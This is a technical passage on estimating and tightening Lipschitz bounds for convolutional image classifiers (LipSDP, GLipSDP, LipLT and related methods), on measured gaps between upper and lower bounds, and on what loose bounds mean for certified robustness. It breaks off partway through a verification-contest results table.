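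Even the corrected method's bound can depend on how a network is written. MaxMin, an activation function that takes two numbers and returns the larger followed by the smaller, has Lipschitz constant 1. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* points out that MaxMin can be rewritten with ReLUs and a skip connection, but applying LipSDP directly to the rewritten form fails to recover the constant of 1.

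Whether this happens depends on the rewriting. One option is

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a).

Exactly one of these two ReLUs is on whenever a and b differ, but LipSDP allows both to have slope 1. Both outputs would then equal a, so changing a would change the output vector by √2 times as much, and the bound can't be below 1.414. If we instead write the minimum as a − ReLU(a − b), both outputs use the same ReLU, and LipSDP gives exactly 1. The paper's own solution is to derive new inequalities for MaxMin and related functions from facts about them, such as the two outputs having the same sum as the two inputs.

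### Why unrolled networks run out of memory

LipSDP needs a weight matrix for each layer, so a convolutional network has to be unrolled first. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image has 65,536 inputs and as many ReLUs, so the matrix inequality has 131,072 rows even with a single hidden layer. Standard solvers compute inverses and factorisations that fill in the zeros, so they have to store full matrices. One matrix of this size takes about 137 gigabytes at eight bytes per number, and a solver needs several. It also stores a table with a row and a column for each of the 65,536 multipliers, which takes another 34 gigabytes.

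The limit comes much earlier on an ordinary computer. GLipSDP, a variant of LipSDP that keeps convolutions compact, was compared with LipSDP on networks trained on handwritten digits. The networks had 2 to 16 convolutional layers with 8 to 32 channels, and the images entering these layers were 14 × 14. On a laptop, LipSDP ran out of memory on every unrolled network except the smallest, which had two layers and eight channels, or 1,568 units per layer. For that network, LipSDP gave a tighter bound than GLipSDP but took more than 5,000 times as long.

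In *Convolutional Neural Networks as 2-D systems*, Gramlich, Pauli and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the unrolled matrix itself, which repeats the same few weights thousands of times. They compare it to control theory, where engineers also found large Toeplitz matrices inefficient for describing systems and switched to models with a small memory.

### A convolution as a system with memory

A one-dimensional convolutional layer can compute its output by reading the signal from left to right and storing the last few values. For the kernel (1, 1), it stores only the previous value, s. At each position, the layer reads a value u, outputs y = s + u, and replaces s with u.

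This small description is enough to prove a bound for signals of any length. For every s and u,

4u² − y² = 2(u² − s²) + (u − s)² ≥ 2(u² − s²).

When we add this inequality up over all positions, the terms on the right cancel except for twice the square of the last value, because each s is the u of the previous position. The remaining term can't be negative, so the squared length of the output is at most four times that of the input, and the layer's norm is at most 2. The factor 2 in front of u² − s² is the unknown that a solver has to find. In control theory, 2s² is the energy stored in the memory, and the inequality means that the layer never puts out more energy than it has received.

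A state space model of an image convolution needs memory in two directions. Gramlich and colleagues use a model that Roesser proposed in 1975. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *State space representations of the Roesser type for convolutional layers*, show how to construct it directly for a convolution. One part of the memory moves along each image row and holds the most recent pixel values, while the other moves down the columns and holds partial sums for the rows below.

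For the 3 × 3 blurring filter, the first part holds the last two pixels of the current row. When the layer reads a new pixel, it applies all three rows of the kernel to that pixel and the two stored ones. It adds one result to the output, adds another to the sum for the next row, and stores the third for the row after that. The filter therefore needs to store four numbers at each position, whatever the size of the image.

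If a kernel reaches r₁ rows up and r₂ columns back, the model's memory holds c_out·r₁ + c_in·r₂ numbers, or 256 for a 3 × 3 layer with 64 input and 64 output channels. Pauli and colleagues prove that no smaller memory is possible when the layer has equally many input and output channels and the weights in the kernel's far corner form an invertible matrix. Gramlich and colleagues had generated their models with symbolic software, which was too slow for the convolutional layers of modern networks. The new method only copies the kernel's weights into place. *LipKernel* (2024) uses models of the same type to build convolutional layers for training.

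GLipSDP combines such a model with the ReLU inequality. For the 64-channel layer, its matrix inequality has 384 rows, compared with 131,072 in the unrolled version: 256 for the memory, 64 for the input channels and 64 for the output channels. GLipSDP uses a separate constraint for each layer, whereas Gramlich and colleagues put the whole network into one large constraint. In the digit experiments, the two methods gave the same bounds, and GLipSDP's speed advantage grew with depth.

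The compact bound holds for images of every size, unlike a bound from the unrolled matrix. But like the peak of the frequency response, it can't reflect the lower norm that zero padding gives on a small image.

### What the compact form loses

The larger loss occurs between layers. GLipSDP passes information from one layer to the next through a matrix X, which assigns a weighted length to any change in the layer's output. To keep the problem small, GLipSDP uses the same c × c matrix X at every pixel, where c is the number of channels, and omits terms that link different pixels. X can therefore represent that the next layer amplifies one channel more than another, but not that it amplifies patterns that alternate between pixels more than constant ones.

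With a single channel, X is one number, and GLipSDP returns the product bound. For example, the four-pixel network's kernels, (1, 2, 1) and (1, −2, 1), each still have a peak response of 4 on a long signal with zero padding. GLipSDP therefore gives 4 × 4 = 16 and misses the entire reduction from misalignment.

The loss doesn't come from treating all positions alike. If we apply the LipSDP inequality to both layers at once, with t = 8 at every position, the condition for a wave that advances by ω per position is

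U² ≥ 64 (1 + cos ω) / (3 − cos ω).

The right-hand side is largest at ω = 0, where it equals 64, so the bound is 8 for a signal of any length. The bound also holds with zero padding, because cutting off the hidden values outside the signal has the same effect as giving those units slope 0, which the inequalities allow.

For a network made only of circular convolutions with stride 1 and ReLUs, we can therefore get the full LipSDP bound without unrolling. By the averaging argument, one multiplier per channel is enough, and the large matrix then splits into one small matrix per frequency. For the 64-channel layer with a convolution after it, this gives 1,024 matrices with 128 rows each, instead of one with 131,072 rows. Most classifiers end with a fully connected layer, which breaks the symmetry because it weights pixels differently, but we can still bound the convolutional part separately.

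GLipSDP has two further sources of looseness. It models each layer as acting on an infinite image, although the real layer cuts its output off at the border. It also stores separate energies for the horizontal and vertical memory, which is exact for one-dimensional signals but may overestimate the norm of an image convolution. Unrolling avoids both problems because its matrix contains the actual padding and it uses no memory. Unrolling also allows a different multiplier at every pixel and a matrix X that links pixels. The only remaining looseness comes from the ReLU inequalities.

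### Bounds for image classifiers

GLipSDP's developers compared the methods on seven trained classifiers, five for handwritten digits and two for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. When a network was too large for a method, they split it into pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds. A dash means the method ran out of memory or there is no result.

| Network | GLipSDP | GLipSDP in pieces | LipSDP in pieces | Product bound |
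|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, digits | 201.5 | 237.8 | 292.4 | 423.7 |
| 2 convolutional + 2 fully connected layers, digits | 7.04 | 10.46 | 9.63 | 16.06 |
| 4 convolutional + 3 fully connected layers, digits | – | 556,400 | 13.2 million | 16.2 million |
| 18-layer residual, fully connected, digits | 7,265 | 59,040 | 127,800 | 443,500 |
| 18-layer residual, convolutional, digits | 362 million | 606 million | 97.8 million | 782 million |
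| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 3,183 | 3,501 | 3,135 | 4,876 |
| 6 convolutional + 2 fully connected layers, CIFAR-10 | – | 12.1 million | – | 16.9 million |

All four columns are upper bounds. Without lower bounds for the same networks, the table shows how much each method improves on the product bound, but not how much of the gap remains.

The second row is the cleanest test of unrolling. Both methods split that network between the convolutional and the fully connected layers, so they differ only in how they treat the two convolutions. Unrolling lowers the bound by 8%, from 10.46 to 9.63, but increases the computing time from 329 seconds to 7,344.

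Unrolling helps much more in the convolutional residual network. Applied block by block, GLipSDP gives a bound of 606 million and LipSDP gives 97.8 million, a factor of 6.2. This is about 25% per block, compounded over the network's eight residual blocks. LipSDP's bound is tighter even though it treats the skip connections more crudely, by adding 1 to the bound of each block's convolutional branch. LipSDP took 21.5 hours, compared with 36 seconds for GLipSDP, even though the blocks work on images of only about 7 × 7 pixels with 16 channels.

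The gain from unrolling varies between networks, and these experiments are too few to show how large it would be in a classifier of normal size.

Splitting a network into pieces can loosen the bound more than keeping the convolutions compact does. GLipSDP gives the two-convolution network a bound of 7.04 when it treats all four layers together, compared with 9.63 when the convolutions are unrolled and the network is split in two. For the fully connected residual network, treating everything together lowers the bound from 59,040 to 7,265, and the product bound is 61 times higher than that. This network has no convolutions, so GLipSDP can use an unrestricted matrix X between its blocks. In the convolutional residual network, joining the blocks lowers the bound by a factor of only 1.7. This is plausibly because X is restricted to one small matrix for all pixels, but the two networks also differ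 in other ways.

Some of the LipSDP figures provide little information about convolutions. In both LeNet-5 networks, each convolutional layer forms its own piece, and for a single layer LipSDP just returns the spectral norm. The improvement from 4,876 to 3,135 on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from the three final fully connected layers, which LipSDP treats together. The same applies to the network with four convolutional layers, where LipSDP in pieces barely improves on the product bound. GLipSDP could treat those four layers together, and its bound is 29 times lower than the product bound. These layers have 32 or 64 channels, so the matrix X can contain a good deal of information about which channels the next layer amplifies.

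Even the best bound for the convolutional residual network, 97.8 million, is far too large to be useful. With that bound, a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of 0.00000007.

### Cheaper methods

Using the zeros in the large matrix can save memory. Each layer shares entries only with its neighbours, so the large constraint is equivalent to a collection of smaller ones. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this equivalence in Chordal-LipSDP, which gives the same bound as LipSDP and is faster, especially for deep networks. The method helps less with unrolled convolutions, because a constraint covering just two neighbouring layers can already be too large.

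*On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* replaces the matrix constraint with an eigenvalue problem, which suits the gradient methods used to train large networks. This helps with convolutional networks because standard eigenvalue algorithms only multiply the matrix by vectors, which doesn't require building the matrix. However, these algorithms, like power iteration, usually approach the largest eigenvalue from below, so a certificate also needs a proven upper bound on the remaining error.

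A third approach, used by ECLipsE, fixes the multipliers one layer at a time instead of searching for all of them together. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces the small semidefinite program for each layer with a formula. The drawback is that both versions choose each layer's multipliers without accounting for the layers after it.

In the four-pixel network, suppose we choose t for the first layer without looking at the second kernel. If a wave has response a in the first layer, a choice of t guarantees that the hidden change z satisfies

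(2t − t²a²)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖²

for that wave, starting from an input change Δx. With no knowledge of the next layer, it is reasonable to make the smallest of these factors as large as possible. The smallest factor belongs to the constant signal, with a = 4, and 2t − 16t² is largest at t = 1/16. The second layer then amplifies the alternating signal by 4, where the factor is 2/16 = 1/8, so the bound is √(16 × 8) = 11.3. Choosing t = 1/8 would have given 8, but only someone who knows that the second layer removes constant signals would choose it.

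*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* generalizes ECLipsE-Fast to a larger family of bounds and reports tighter results than ECLipsE-Fast. Even so, in March 2025 it described methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than the product bound.

LipLT avoids semidefinite programming altogether. It uses the identity ReLU(v) = v/2 + |v|/2, which splits a network with one hidden layer into a linear part and a part with absolute values. Taking absolute values never increases a distance, so

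L ≤ ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖.

The first term uses the combined matrix, which accounts for misalignment, and the second is half the product bound. For the four-pixel network, the result is ½ × 4 + ½ × 16 = 10.

For deeper networks, LipLT applies the same split at every ReLU layer. If Lⱼ is the bound for the output of linear layer j before its ReLUs, the bound for three linear layers is

L₃ = ¼‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ¼‖W₃W₂‖·L₁ + ½‖W₃‖·L₂.

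For a network with K linear layers, LipLT needs K(K + 1)/2 norms, one for each run of consecutive layers. For convolutions, a program can estimate these norms by running the layers in sequence without their ReLUs, so it doesn't have to unroll them. The last term in each layer's bound is always half the previous layer's bound times the new layer's norm. LipLT can therefore improve on the product bound by at most a factor of 2 per ReLU layer, however badly the layers are aligned.

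All of these methods give tighter bounds if the bound only has to hold near one image, because some ReLUs can't switch there. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), every unit of the four-pixel network receives 4. The input has to move a distance of at least 4/√6 ≈ 1.63 to bring any of them to zero. Within that distance all four slopes are 1, so the network is linear and its Lipschitz constant is 4 instead of 6. LipSDP reaches this value if it uses the known slopes instead of the range from 0 to 1. This takes considerably more computation, because a program has to determine which units can switch for each image and then solve a new problem.

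## How large is the measured gap, and what was it measured against?

Published gap ratios for ordinary networks range from under 3 to about 10⁴⁰. Except for networks small enough that the Lipschitz constant can be computed exactly, researchers get these ratios by dividing an upper bound on the constant by the largest sensitivity they found at particular inputs. The ratio is therefore the largest factor by which the bound could overestimate the constant, and it is higher when the search misses the inputs where the network is most sensitive.

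### Bose's measurements

Bose measured the gap on small classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The fully connected digit classifier classified 96.9% of the test images correctly after four training epochs. The convolutional network, once converted to a fully connected one, classified 54% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

To find a lower bound, Bose's algorithm shuffles the 10,000 test images and splits them into sets of N images. Within each set, it computes

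‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖

for every pair of images and keeps the largest value. Bose also drew two histograms of the ratios for shuffled pairs of images, which give a second set of figures:

| Network | Product bound | LipSDP | Largest pair ratio | Product bound ÷ pair ratio | LipSDP ÷ pair ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 997.5 | 406.7 | 27.9 | 36 | 15 |
| Fully connected, digits (histogram) | 2,041.6 | 800.5 | 18.9 | 108 | 42 |
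| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 727.1 | – | 19.3 | 38 | – |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 (histogram) | 733.2 | – | 2.25 | 326 | – |

Bose summarises these results as a 20- to 50-fold gap between the tight bound (LipSDP's) and the actual Lipschitz constant. The table gives ratios of 15 and 42, both for fully connected networks. Bose proposed unrolling so that LipSDP could handle convolutional networks, but did not have the resources to run it on the unrolled network, so the gap was not measured on convolutional networks. For those, Bose has only the product bound, which is itself uncertain because it would be too low if the layer norms came from uncorrected reshaped kernels.

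The two convolutional rows have nearly the same product bound, but their largest pair ratios differ by a factor of 8.6. Bose doesn't state how many pairs went into the histogram. A smaller or less lucky sample could explain the difference, in which case the 326-fold gap is mostly a result of the search.

Bose concludes from the histograms that a convolutional network has a much lower constant than a fully connected network of similar size. The evidence is weak. The other two experiments give 19.3 and 27.9, which are much closer together, and the networks classify different kinds of images. All four figures are also lower bounds, so they don't show which network has the larger constant.

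Bose calls the largest pair ratio the actual Lipschitz constant, and argues that the measurements converge to it. With sets of 50 digits, the largest ratio in a set was 15.2 on average and 20.6 at most. With sets of 5,000, the average was 27.6 and the maximum 27.9. But the average and maximum would approach each other for any network as the sets grow, because the 10,000 test images make 200 sets of 50 but only two sets of 5,000. With a single set of 10,000, they would be the same number.

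Comparing more pairs raised the lower bound from 20.6 with 245,000 pairs to 27.9 with 25 million. Once the algorithm has compared all 50 million pairs of test images, the figure can't rise further, but the network may still be steeper at other inputs.

### Why pairs of images give low figures

To see what a pair ratio measures, follow the straight line from x to y. If J is the Jacobian at each point on the line, the total change in the output is

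f(y) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + s(y − x)) (y − x) ds.

The pair ratio can be much smaller than the Lipschitz constant for two reasons. The two images fix the direction y − x, and the Jacobian may hardly stretch vectors in that direction. The integral also averages over the line between the images, so a short segment where the function is steep adds little to the ratio.

The four-pixel network has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 6. The zero image and the constant image (1, 1, 1, 1) give a ratio of output distance to input distance of 0, because the first layer turns the constant image into (4, 4, 4, 4) and the second layer maps that to zero. The zero image and an image with a single bright pixel, (1, 0, 0, 0), give a ratio of √8 ≈ 2.83, because the layers turn the second image into (2, 1, 0, 1) and then (−2, 0, 2, 0). The images (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) give a ratio of 4.

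The spectral norm of the Jacobian at a single input is usually a better lower bound, because it covers every direction. The four-pixel network's Jacobian has norm 4 at any image with only positive pixels, so we don't need to find a suitable second image. At the input (3, −1, −5, −1), where only one unit is on, the norm is 6.

The choice of direction matters more when there are many pixels. Suppose a network has one output and a gradient of length 1, and the image has 784 pixels, as in the digit dataset. A step in a random direction typically changes the output by 1/√784 = 1/28 of the step's length. Differences between real images are not random directions, so for them the fraction can be larger or smaller.

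Jacobian norms at sampled points can also miss steep regions that comparing a pair of points would detect. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is flat below 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and is flat again after that. Its slope is zero at both x = −1 and x = 2, but the pair ratio for these two points is 1/3.

Khromov and Singh compared the two methods on a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, trained on 4,000 short signals. After 50,000 passes through the data, the largest pair ratio was 8.84, and the largest Jacobian norm at the same signals was 19.39. At the eight stages of training they checked, the largest Jacobian norm was 1.4 to 2.2 times the largest pair ratio.

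If Bose's pair ratios were too low by a factor of 2.2, the LipSDP ratios of 15 and 42 would fall to about 7 and 19. We can't use one small network to correct the ratios for others, but the comparison shows how much a published gap can depend on the method used for the lower bound.

Jacobian norms take more computation than pair ratios. A pair ratio only requires running the network once per image and comparing the outputs. A Jacobian typically requires a backward pass for every output, and for a photograph classifier with 1,000 classes it is a matrix with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Khromov and Singh estimate that computing it for all 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, would take almost as much computation as training the network.

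### Forty orders of magnitude in ResNet50

Khromov and Singh measured a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude between the product bound for ResNet50 and the largest Jacobian norm over 200,000 ImageNet images. They trained the network three times and compared the two values at several stages of training.

Before training, the product bound was already about 10²⁷. We would expect most of this from depth alone, because a wide layer with random weights has a norm of about 2.83, and multiplying 50 such norms gives about 4 × 10²².

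The gap also widens during training. In the curves that Khromov and Singh fitted to the last 30 of the 90 passes through the data, the product bound grew about 19-fold while the lower bound grew about 22%. Measurements of the same architecture at different stages of training can therefore give very different gaps.

The Lipschitz constant could be anywhere between the two bounds, so Khromov and Singh checked whether their lower bound was far too small. They ran several of these checks on smaller networks.

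First, they varied the number of images. Using a subset makes the lower bound only slightly worse. For ResNet18, the largest Jacobian norm among 50,000 random images was 220 on average, and among 200,000 images it was 249. These are 21% and 11% below the maximum over the whole training set, which must therefore be about 279.

They then looked for larger Jacobian norms between images by averaging pairs of the 1,000 images at which ResNet18 had the largest norms. The norms at these averages were typically larger than at ordinary images, but by less than a factor of two.

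For six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, replacing the original images with adversarially altered ones, each changed by a distance of at most 0.5, changed the largest Jacobian norm by between −6% and +4.5%. Adding random noise to one-dimensional signals also made little difference to the largest norm. The ratio of output change to input change between an image and its altered version was about 80% of the largest Jacobian norm at the original images, compared with 46% for ordinary pairs in the 256-unit network. The adversarial figure is presumably higher because the direction of an adversarial change is chosen deliberately.

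All of these checks gave lower bounds of a similar size, but none searched directly for the input with the largest Jacobian norm. Adversarial attacks search for inputs that cause errors, and the Jacobian norm is not necessarily largest there. The mixtures cover little of the input space, since 1,000 images and their averages span at most 1,000 of its 150,528 dimensions. A stronger test would start from many inputs, including ones that don't look like images, and repeatedly change each one to increase its Jacobian norm.

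Judging by results from other networks, the product bound probably accounts for most of the gap. In the small networks whose constants Jordan and Dimakis computed exactly, sampling gradients underestimated the constant by a factor of at most 1.7. For very wide random networks, the product bound is provably too large by an exponential factor. But nobody has proved that ResNet50's constant is close to its lower bound.

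### Near the data or over all inputs?

Khromov and Singh argue that the most relevant quantity is the network's largest sensitivity on or near realistic inputs, which they call the effective Lipschitz constant. The effective constant can't exceed the global one, and the largest Jacobian norm on the training images is a lower bound on both. They argue that this lower bound reflects the network's behaviour much better than the product bound.

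They illustrate this with a classifier of points in the plane. They drew 15 points from each of three overlapping clusters and trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units until it classified all 45 points correctly. The largest Jacobian norm at the training points was 135.8. A search over a million points in the square from −5 to 5 found a maximum of 144.2, and extending the square to run from −10 to 10 gave the same value. The product bound was 389.1.

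The lower bound from 45 points was therefore only 6% below the result of the dense search, while the product bound was 2.7 times that result. Khromov and Singh explain that the network is steepest near class boundaries, where its output has to change quickly, and that some training points lie close to those boundaries.

This example has only two inputs, so a million points can cover the square with a spacing of 0.01. No grid comes close to covering the space of images. If a network is steep only where ten particular pixel values each lie in a particular tenth of their range, a random image has a one in ten billion chance of landing there.

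Even a perfect search over images can miss the global constant. In the four-pixel network, the first kernel has only positive weights, so if no pixel is negative, no ReLU receives a negative input and the network acts as a single linear map with norm 4. A search over such images can't give a lower bound above 4. The slope of 6 occurs only at inputs with negative pixels, which ordinary images don't have.

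A certificate against an attacker who must produce a valid image could use 4 as its Lipschitz bound, because we can prove that 4 holds for all images without negative pixels, and the straight line between two such images never leaves that set. The certificate needs a proof because an estimate from a sample of inputs, such as Khromov and Singh's, can't rule out a steeper point close to an image, even if the effective constant is the right quantity to estimate.

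Their argument is therefore stronger for studying how networks behave than for certifying them. The lower bound is more useful than an upper bound like 10⁴⁰ for finding out whether training or network width makes a classifier more sensitive.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The gap remains large in more recent measurements. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) compared the product bound with a local estimate for two kinds of image classifier, ResNet-110, an ordinary 110-layer residual network, and LiResNet, a residual network designed to keep its Lipschitz constant small. They trained versions of both on images with added noise. To estimate the local constant, they searched within a distance of 0.15 of each image, moving step by step towards larger changes in the output.

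| Network | Standard deviation of training noise | Local estimate | Product bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 235 | 2.34 × 10¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁸ |
| ResNet-110 | 0.25 | 25 | 3.19 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.32 × 10¹¹ | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| LiResNet | 0 | 22 | 37 | 1.7 |
| LiResNet | 0.25 | 7.9 | 9 | 1.1 |

Training ResNet-110 with the strongest noise reduced its local estimate by a factor of 62 but raised its product bound by a factor of 5.6. Anyone who looked only at the product bound would conclude that the noise had made the network more sensitive.

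The LiResNet rows can be used to check the search, because the true constant can't be larger than the product bound. For the network trained without noise, the search found at least 22/37, or 59%, of the true value. The search may work less well on ResNet-110, where there is no tight upper bound to check it against. Delattre and colleagues warn that their local estimates can't be used directly for certification.

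ResNet-110 has more than twice as many layers as ResNet50 but a far smaller gap, so depth alone doesn't determine the size of the gap. ResNet-110's gap of 10⁸ is equivalent to a factor of about 1.2 per layer, and ResNet50's gap of 10⁴⁰ to about 6.3. The networks also differ in width and in the images they classify, and the product bounds may differ in how they treat batch normalisation, which Khromov and Singh bounded separately from the convolutions.

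*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) gives an upper bound that is valid in a ball around a single input to a fully connected network. The method works through the layers in order. For each unit, it bounds how fast the unit's input can change and multiplies by the radius of the ball to get the range of values the unit can receive. It uses this range to narrow the possible slopes of the activation function, then uses the narrower slopes to bound the next layer. As the ball shrinks, the upper bound approaches the Jacobian norm at the ball's centre.

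The reported product bound for one network is 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while its Jacobian norm at the centre is 0.0015. The ratio is about 2 × 10¹³, but it reflects both the looseness of the product bound and how much flatter the network is at the centre than elsewhere in the input space.

The product bound also depends on how a network's weights are scaled between layers. If we divide a ReLU unit's incoming weights and any bias by 100 and multiply its outgoing weights by 100, the network computes the same function. In the four-pixel network, doing this to one unit increases the product bound from 16 to about 870, although the true constant is still 6. LipSDP still gives 8, because the unit's multiplier can be adjusted to cancel the rescaling.

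Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, prove that such rescaling can make the product bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large. They also search for the scaling that gives the smallest product bound. On a three-layer digit classifier with 100 units per layer, the search lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE reached 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's reduction in about a tenth of the time.

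Some published gaps would probably shrink if researchers rescaled the weights before computing the product bound. In a convolutional network, using one scaling factor per channel would keep every layer a convolution. Kuang and colleagues don't give a lower bound for their digit classifier, so we can use their three figures to compare the upper bounds, but not to tell how far any of them is from the true constant.

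### How to report a gap ratio

A useful report of the gap gives the upper and lower bounds as well as their ratio. For the upper bound, readers need to know how the paper computes each layer's norm, whether it merges batch normalisation into the convolutions, and whether it rescales the weights. For the lower bound, they need to know whether it comes from pairs of inputs, Jacobian norms or a directed search, and how many inputs it covers.

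Both bounds must apply to the same function. Khromov and Singh found that converting a network's scores into probabilities dramatically reduced its measured sensitivity, so dividing a bound for the scores by a sensitivity of the probabilities would exaggerate the gap. Converting scores into logarithms of probabilities can instead increase the sensitivity. If a ten-class network is certain of one class, raising that class's score by 1 lowers the other nine logarithms by 1 each, so a change of length 1 in the scores becomes a change of length 3 in the logarithms. Bose uses these logarithms in the training loss but doesn't specify whether the pair ratios use them too.

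The measured constant also depends on how the inputs are scaled. Khromov and Singh divide ResNet50's pixel values by about 0.225 before they enter the network, so a constant measured after that step has to be multiplied by about 4.4 to apply to pixel values between 0 and 1. The ratio of the two bounds is unaffected if both use the same scale, but comparing individual figures from different papers can be misleading.

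The report should state which inputs each bound covers. Dividing a global upper bound by a sensitivity measured near the data gives a valid gap ratio for the global constant, but measuring how loose a local bound is requires a lower bound from the same region.

The Lipschitz constant of Bose's first digit classifier is at least 27.9, the largest ratio among about 25 million pairs of test images. It is at most 406.7, the LipSDP bound, provided that the program used only diagonal multipliers. In that case, the LipSDP bound is at most 14.6 times too high for this network. For the convolutional network with a largest pair ratio of 19.3, the constant lies between 19.3 and 727.1, provided that the layer norms are those of the full convolutions.

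## What does a loose bound mean for a claim of certified robustness?

A loose upper bound weakens certificates but doesn't make them false. For ordinary convolutional networks, the certified radii become too small to be useful, although other methods can sometimes prove stronger guarantees for the same network. Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, which deployed networks don't use.

### From the bound to the radius

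The certified radius is the margin divided by √2 times the upper bound. For the first digit classifier that Bose measured, an image with a margin of 10 gets the following radii:

| Number used for L | Type | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 997.5 (product bound) | Upper bound | 0.0071 |
| 406.7 (LipSDP) | Upper bound | 0.0174 |
| 27.9 (largest pair ratio) | Lower bound | 0.253 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the first radius allows a change of one brightness step in at most three pixels, and the second in at most 19. The third, 0.253, would allow a change of two steps in all 784 pixels, but it is only an upper limit on what this formula could certify for this image, even with the exact Lipschitz constant, because 27.9 is a lower bound on that constant.

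Papers on CIFAR-10 often report certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141. To certify a prediction at that radius, the margin has to exceed √2 × 0.141, or about 0.2, times the Lipschitz bound. Bose's convolutional network has a product bound of 727, so it would need a margin of about 145. After softmax, that margin makes the top class about 10⁶³ times as likely as the runner-up. Training does little to produce such margins, because the usual cross-entropy loss is already close to zero at a margin of 10.

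Multiplying all the scores by 15 would raise a margin of 10 to 150, but it would also raise the bound from 727 to 10,905. In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) calculate the radius by dividing the score difference for each rival class by that difference's Lipschitz constant and taking the smallest result, so any common factor cancels. They also point out that training for larger margins does not necessarily move images further from the decision boundary, because the scores may change faster near it instead.

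### Fragile networks and loose bounds

The bounds of 406.7 and 997.5 both give sound certificates, but the looser one proves less about the network.

A small certified radius doesn't show that a network is fragile, since proving that a prediction is fragile requires an adversarial example. Rescaling the weights of one unit in the four-pixel network raises its product bound from 16 to about 870 without changing any output. The certified radii become 54 times smaller, while the distance to the nearest adversarial example stays the same.

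A large gap ratio does not show that a network is robust. The ratio is the upper bound divided by the sensitivity found, so it can be huge even when the sensitivity is large. The ordinary ResNet-110 that Delattre and colleagues trained without noise has a gap ratio of about 10⁸, but their search near its input images found output changes 235 times as large as the input changes. At that rate, a margin of 10 could disappear within a distance of 0.03.

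### Why certified accuracy doesn't follow the gap ratio

Certified accuracy is the share of test images whose margins exceed a threshold proportional to the Lipschitz bound. How many images fall below the threshold depends on how the margins are distributed. Suppose a network classifies every test image correctly, with margins spread evenly between 0 and 10. At a radius of 36/255, a bound of 5 requires a margin of 1 and certifies 90% of the images. Doubling the bound lowers this only to 80%. A bound of 50 certifies none, so certified accuracy is also zero for any larger bound, even 10⁴⁰.

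Attacks limit how many more predictions a tighter bound could certify, because no method can certify a prediction that an attack has changed. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) gives figures for a fully connected CIFAR-10 classifier trained to keep its Lipschitz bound small. At a radius of 0.141, the Lipschitz check certifies 46.1% of the predictions, and attacks change at least 33.4%. The remaining 20.5% are undecided. A perfect method could therefore certify at most 66.6%, or 1.44 times as many as the Lipschitz check, however large the gap ratio is. For a digit classifier at a radius of 0.3, the check certifies 95.7%, which leaves at most 4.3 percentage points to gain.

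### Local Lipschitz bounds

A local certificate can't extend beyond the region its bound covers, so a smaller region isn't always better. Suppose an image has a margin of 10, and the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 50 within a distance of 0.5 and at most 20 within a distance of 0.1. The larger region gives a certified radius of 0.141. For the smaller region the formula gives 0.354, but the bound holds only within 0.1, so the certified radius is 0.1. A program therefore has to try several regions and keep the largest certified radius.

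Xu and Sivaranjani tried eight region sizes, from 1/2 down to 1/256, on a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units. They had trained it to have small gradients, and its product bound was 236.4. Over 20 inputs, the average certified radius was 6.14 times as large as with the product bound. Some of that gain comes from correcting for misaligned layers, which a global semidefinite bound would also do, rather than from locality.

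These certificates are deterministic and use Euclidean distance, like the global ones, but each image needs a new computation. Xu and Sivaranjani recommend global methods for large regions, where the local bound is close to the global one. They left convolutional networks to future work. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues doubt that local Lipschitz bounds have any advantage over other local methods, which can be more accurate for a similar amount of computation.

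### Bound propagation with branching

Bound propagation bounds the scores directly, without using a Lipschitz constant. It starts from a set of allowed inputs, usually all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. It then computes the range of values that each unit can receive. In the four-pixel network, if each pixel of the input (1, 1, 1, 1) may change by 0.5, every unit receives a value between 2 and 6, so all the ReLUs stay on.

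If a ReLU could be either on or off, the method encloses its output between straight lines, which loses precision. Branching restores the precision by splitting the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. The program continues until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time. A proof is deterministic, but it covers only one image and one value of ε.

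Tools of this kind that run on graphics processors did best in the July 2026 verification contest, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also produced these results for six convolutional networks, with 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
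|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
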